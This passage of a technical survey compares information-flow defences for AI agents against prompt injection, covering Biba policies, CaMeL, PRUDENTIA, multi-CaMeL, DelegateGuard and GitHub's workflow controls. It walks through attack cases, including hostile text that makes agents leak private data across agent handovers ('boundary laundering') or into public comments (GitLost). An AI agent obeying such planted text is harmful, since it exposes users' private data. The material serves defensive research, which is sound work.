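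In the hypothetical project, anything a stranger has influenced has level 0, and the published package requires level 1. Under the low-water mark policy, both programs start at level 1. Under the strict policy, the owners have to run the triage bot at level 0 so that it can read strangers' issues.

| Step | Low-water mark policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bot reads the stranger's issue | Allowed; the bot falls from 1 to 0 | Allowed |
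| Bot saves its notes in a level-0 file | Allowed | Allowed |
| Release job reads the notes | Allowed; the job falls from 1 to 0 | Refused |
| Release job publishes the package | Refused | Allowed, without the notes |

Both policies keep the stranger's words out of the package. The strict policy only prevents the project from using the notes in a release, but under the low-water mark policy the notes stop the release, so anyone could block new versions by opening an issue. Biba conceded that the low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". A program could shut itself out of files it needed to change, and the only recovery was to restart it.

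His third policy, the ring policy, lets a program read anything and keep its level, but makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. Many of the compromised build pipelines worked this way but didn't do the checking. TanStack's release run, for example, restored the poisoned cache and kept its right to publish.

GitHub's read-only cache rule applies Biba's rule on changes to a single channel, the default branch's cache.

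### Labels on what an agent reads

An integrity label on a piece of data records how far a system trusts the parties who influenced that data. Labels are harder to apply to an AI agent than to a file, because the agent's model reads the user's request and a stranger's message together. Siu and colleagues point out that judging an action requires knowing which inputs caused it, which software can only infer from the workings of a neural network. Most label systems avoid the problem by assuming that everything the model has read influenced everything it writes.

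*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual rules. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that draws on both kinds becomes untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

Software outside the model then compares the labels with a policy before each tool call. According to Kolluri and colleagues, two policies are enough for most practical cases:

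- **Trusted action:** the agent may act only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who may read it.

A tool that sends data has to satisfy at least one of the two policies, and other consequential tools have to satisfy the first. In the earlier mail agent example, a stranger's message influenced the decision to forward private mail, and the outside recipient had no right to read it, so forwarding it would violate both policies. Labels can therefore stop the third-party variant of the confused deputy.

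But the agent also has Biba's low-water mark problem. After it reads one stranger's message, its whole context is treated as untrusted, and it can no longer take any action that requires trust, even one the user wanted.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how the parts of CaMeL fit together:

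1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that specifies the tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the task requires reading untrusted text, a separate quarantined model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

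Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to a named colleague. Hostile text in the notes can distort the summary but can't add a recipient, because the planning model chose the recipient before any model read the notes. But if the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, the hostile text can change the address, and only the check on the tags can stop a leak.

Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a common test with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer system, ELBA, on the messaging tasks. Both resisted all 105 attacks with every model tested, even with the policy checks turned off. This is good evidence for separating planning from reading, but it is little evidence of how much the tags add.

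CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because its planning model has to write a program, whereas an ordinary agent only has to choose a tool.

The protection has some gaps. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that CaMeL assumes tools behave as described, so a malicious tool is outside its scope. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) identifies a gap in the tracking itself. A program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an untrusted message meets some condition. If the condition fails, CaMeL doesn't tag the value, even though the "no" depends on the message just as a "yes" would. Each such leak reveals only one bit, and most tracking systems tolerate leaks of this kind.

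For ordinary users, the bigger limitation is that the planning model can't respond to what the quarantined model finds. A user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email needs the agent to read the email before planning.

### Successors that need fewer approvals

FIDES, another 2025 system, hides untrusted text from the planning model. The model can choose to read the text, but doing so tightens the limits on what it can do afterwards. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily.

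They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label systems. Those tests compared secured agents working without human help with undefended agents that were free to do anything. In practice, companies that use undefended agents make a person approve their consequential actions. If every agent has to get approval for whatever its policy doesn't allow, labels reduce the number of interruptions. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

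| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels; a person approves every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed roughly half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). No attack could succeed in the AgentDojo comparison, because the researchers assumed that a person would reject any harmful request. On WASP, a test with simulated websites, attackers diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA was never diverted and needed no approvals. The WASP tasks were easy for such a system, since an agent can post a comment or vote for a post without basing its plan on what strangers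 have written.

### Tags that disappear between agents

An agent that tracks influence correctly can still lose track of it when it hands work to another agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this boundary laundering. In their demonstration, three agents each used CaMeL, with no additional policies:

| Actor | Rights it held | How it treated the hostile text |
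|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Put text in a database of job applicants | Wrote it |
| Database agent | Query the database | As untrusted data |
| Orchestrator | Give tasks to the other two agents | As untrusted data, until it put the text in a request |
| Notification agent | Send email and chat messages | As part of its user's request |

The user had asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague by chat. The notification agent sent it, but also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had followed its own rules. A check was missing at the last handover, where the orchestrator's request reached the notification agent without the tags.

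Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. Only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The improvement from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, so most of the benefit in that test came from protecting the agents individually. The demonstration matters more because it shows that an attacker who targets the boundary can get through. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the less protected systems, but the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

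### Joining labels to delegated rights

A label can show that a stranger influenced a payment order, but not whether the user authorised the agent to make payments or has since cancelled the task. Two systems therefore check both who influenced an action and whether the user gave the agent authority to take it.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that runs just before each tool call. It traces whether untrusted or protected data could have reached the call, and compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises. The system had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in 14. It lowered task completion by at most three percentage points.

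Most of the security gain came from comparing effects with the user's request, which is mainly a check of the delegation record. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a stricter version than the one they tested. The tested version could restore a call after the tracing had blocked it.

*DelegateGuard* puts both kinds of information into a single grant. The grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the labels of the data the holder may handle, and the permitted operations and destinations. It also limits how many more times the holder can delegate. An agent can pass on only a narrower grant, and revoking a grant also revokes every grant that came from it. A program outside the model checks each action.

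For example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator has a sub-agent format the summary. The sub-agent's grant covers data with the contract's label but lets it send the result only to the user. If hostile text in the contract makes the sub-agent try to send the terms elsewhere, the program blocks the transfer.

One small open model attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 tests, and another did so in 44. *DelegateGuard* blocked every attempt, as expected, because each one went beyond the grant. A longer test with conversations between agents was more informative. Private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacks without protection and in nine with *DelegateGuard*, which still let the agents complete all 45 harmless tasks.

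All nine leaks came from a code-review task in which the sub-agent was allowed to post to a publicly visible comment. The other defences did no better overall:

| Defence, in tests of complete workflows | Share of attacks that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Labels alone | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
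| *DelegateGuard* | 20% | 100% |

Joining labels to rights, then, stopped no more leaks than a simple list of permitted destinations. It did make a difference in ten other cases. In five, an agent acted after someone had cancelled its task, and in five, it sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. *DelegateGuard* refused all ten, while the list and the system with labels alone allowed them.

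### GitHub's design, tested against GitLost

GitHub uses a different approach in Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so the agent runs without credentials in its own container (an isolated environment). Separate containers hold the tokens and forward the agent's requests to the model and to GitHub.

The agent can read the project but can't change it. It proposes changes, such as comments or pull requests, which the system holds until the agent has stopped. A later stage then rejects kinds of change that the workflow's author didn't allow, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web links. Only changes that pass all these checks go through.

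GitHub also announced controls that would depend on whether a repository is public or private, and on what role the author of an issue or comment has in the project. The role-based control would filter an agent's input by how much the project trusts the person who wrote it.

GitLost, in which an agent copied a private file into a public comment, shows how much depends on those later controls:

| Control | Effect on GitLost |
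|---|---|
| Agent has no credentials | None; another component fetched the private file for it |
| Limits on the kind and number of changes | None; the workflow allowed a comment, and one was enough |
| Removal of secrets | Probably none; an introductory file need not contain a password or token |
| Filter on authors | Blocks it, if the filter judges the stranger who wrote the issue and not the automation that assigned it |
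| Rule on public and private data | Blocks it, because the public may not read the private file |

Integrity labels alone would not have prevented the leak. Biba's rules stop untrusted data from damaging something more trusted, and a public comment requires little trust. The permitted-flow policy would have refused the comment based on the data's list of permitted readers, whatever the stranger had written. *DelegateGuard* would also have refused it if the grant had not covered private data. If the grant had allowed private data in public comments, the leak would have been within the agent's rights, as in the code-review task.

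### When labels spread to everything

Labels accumulate because combining data never makes it more trusted or less private. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, where every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The agent then has to ask a person about every consequential action, just as it would without labels.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues measured this spread, known as label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using simulations of several agents working together. Their labels marked sensitive data, but integrity labels spread by the same rule. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, they counted how many calls ended up with a sensitive label. They compared each arrangement of agents with an ideal one, in which agents that needed each other's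 results could communicate directly.

A central orchestrator, a common design for AI agents, gave the worst result of the standard layouts, about five percentage points above the ideal. Everything passed through the orchestrator, so it collected every label. Direct links between all the agents matched the ideal, but the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped.

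None of these changes stopped the spread, and even the ideal arrangement lost some useful work. The simulation didn't use real models, so its percentages may not apply to working systems. The reason for the orchestrator's poor result should still apply to them.

Software can also try to work out which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels from the rest. *Sightline* (2026) did this for an agent running a small open model. It removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and kept almost all of those linked to actual attacks. Its episode miss rate, which measures overlooked influence, was 3.9%. Because this method only estimates influence, a system that relies on it loses the guarantee that made labels attractive. That may be acceptable when a mistake would miscategorize an issue, but probably not when it would lead to a malicious release.

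### Who may restore trust

Most useful systems eventually have to trust something an outsider wrote. For example, maintainers accept pull requests from strangers, and a user may want an agent to follow a recipe. Endorsement, like Abadi and Fournet's Accept, is the deliberate decision to treat particular untrusted data as trusted. Declassification is the equivalent decision to release private data.

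A stranger's text should not become trusted just because a model has reworded it. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep their memory between requests, prevents this by giving a quarantined model's summary the lowest trust level of anything that went into it.

If an email contains ten tasks, PRUDENTIA lets the user endorse the whole email once instead of approving ten separate actions. That one decision covers everything in the email, including any line that an attacker has added. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only on harmless tasks, so their results don't show how often users would endorse a hostile email. They chose not to let users declassify data in the same way, because whether to release private data depends too much on the situation.

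Ordinary software can make some endorsements safely by limiting the outputs that untrusted text can produce. Willison's original pattern lets the planning model see a quarantined model's answer if it comes from a fixed set. The triage bot with five fixed labels works this way, and its endorsement is safe as long as each label is harmless.

Someone also has to set the rules correctly. When the researchers added one outside destination to *DelegateGuard*'s grants, as an administrator might do for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded even though the program enforced the grants exactly.

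### Approval as a routine

All these systems send the difficult cases to a person. That helps only if the person considers each one, and people who see many security prompts tend to start approving them without reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that when approving an agent's actions has become a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its settings indicate.

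The same work lists evidence that would reveal this. An organisation can record how long reviewers take, how often they change or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the action will affect. A reviewer who approves every request within two seconds probably provides no protection. The organisation can also mix in wrong but harmless proposals, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

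Labels could help by reducing the number of approval requests and showing where the data behind each one came from. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA cut approval requests by almost two-thirds compared with an agent that had no labels. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it didn't test whether people would examine the remaining requests more carefully.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes giving agents firm limits and having people check a sample of their actions. It hypothesizes that when there are many actions, checking a sample carefully catches more errors than approving each one. Research on how people monitor automation supports this idea, but the paper reports no experiment of its own. It recommends more autonomy only for actions that are limited in scope and that someone can verify and reverse. A wrong label on an issue meets these conditions, but a published package or a leaked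 private file doesn't, because other people may download it before a reviewer finds it in a sample.
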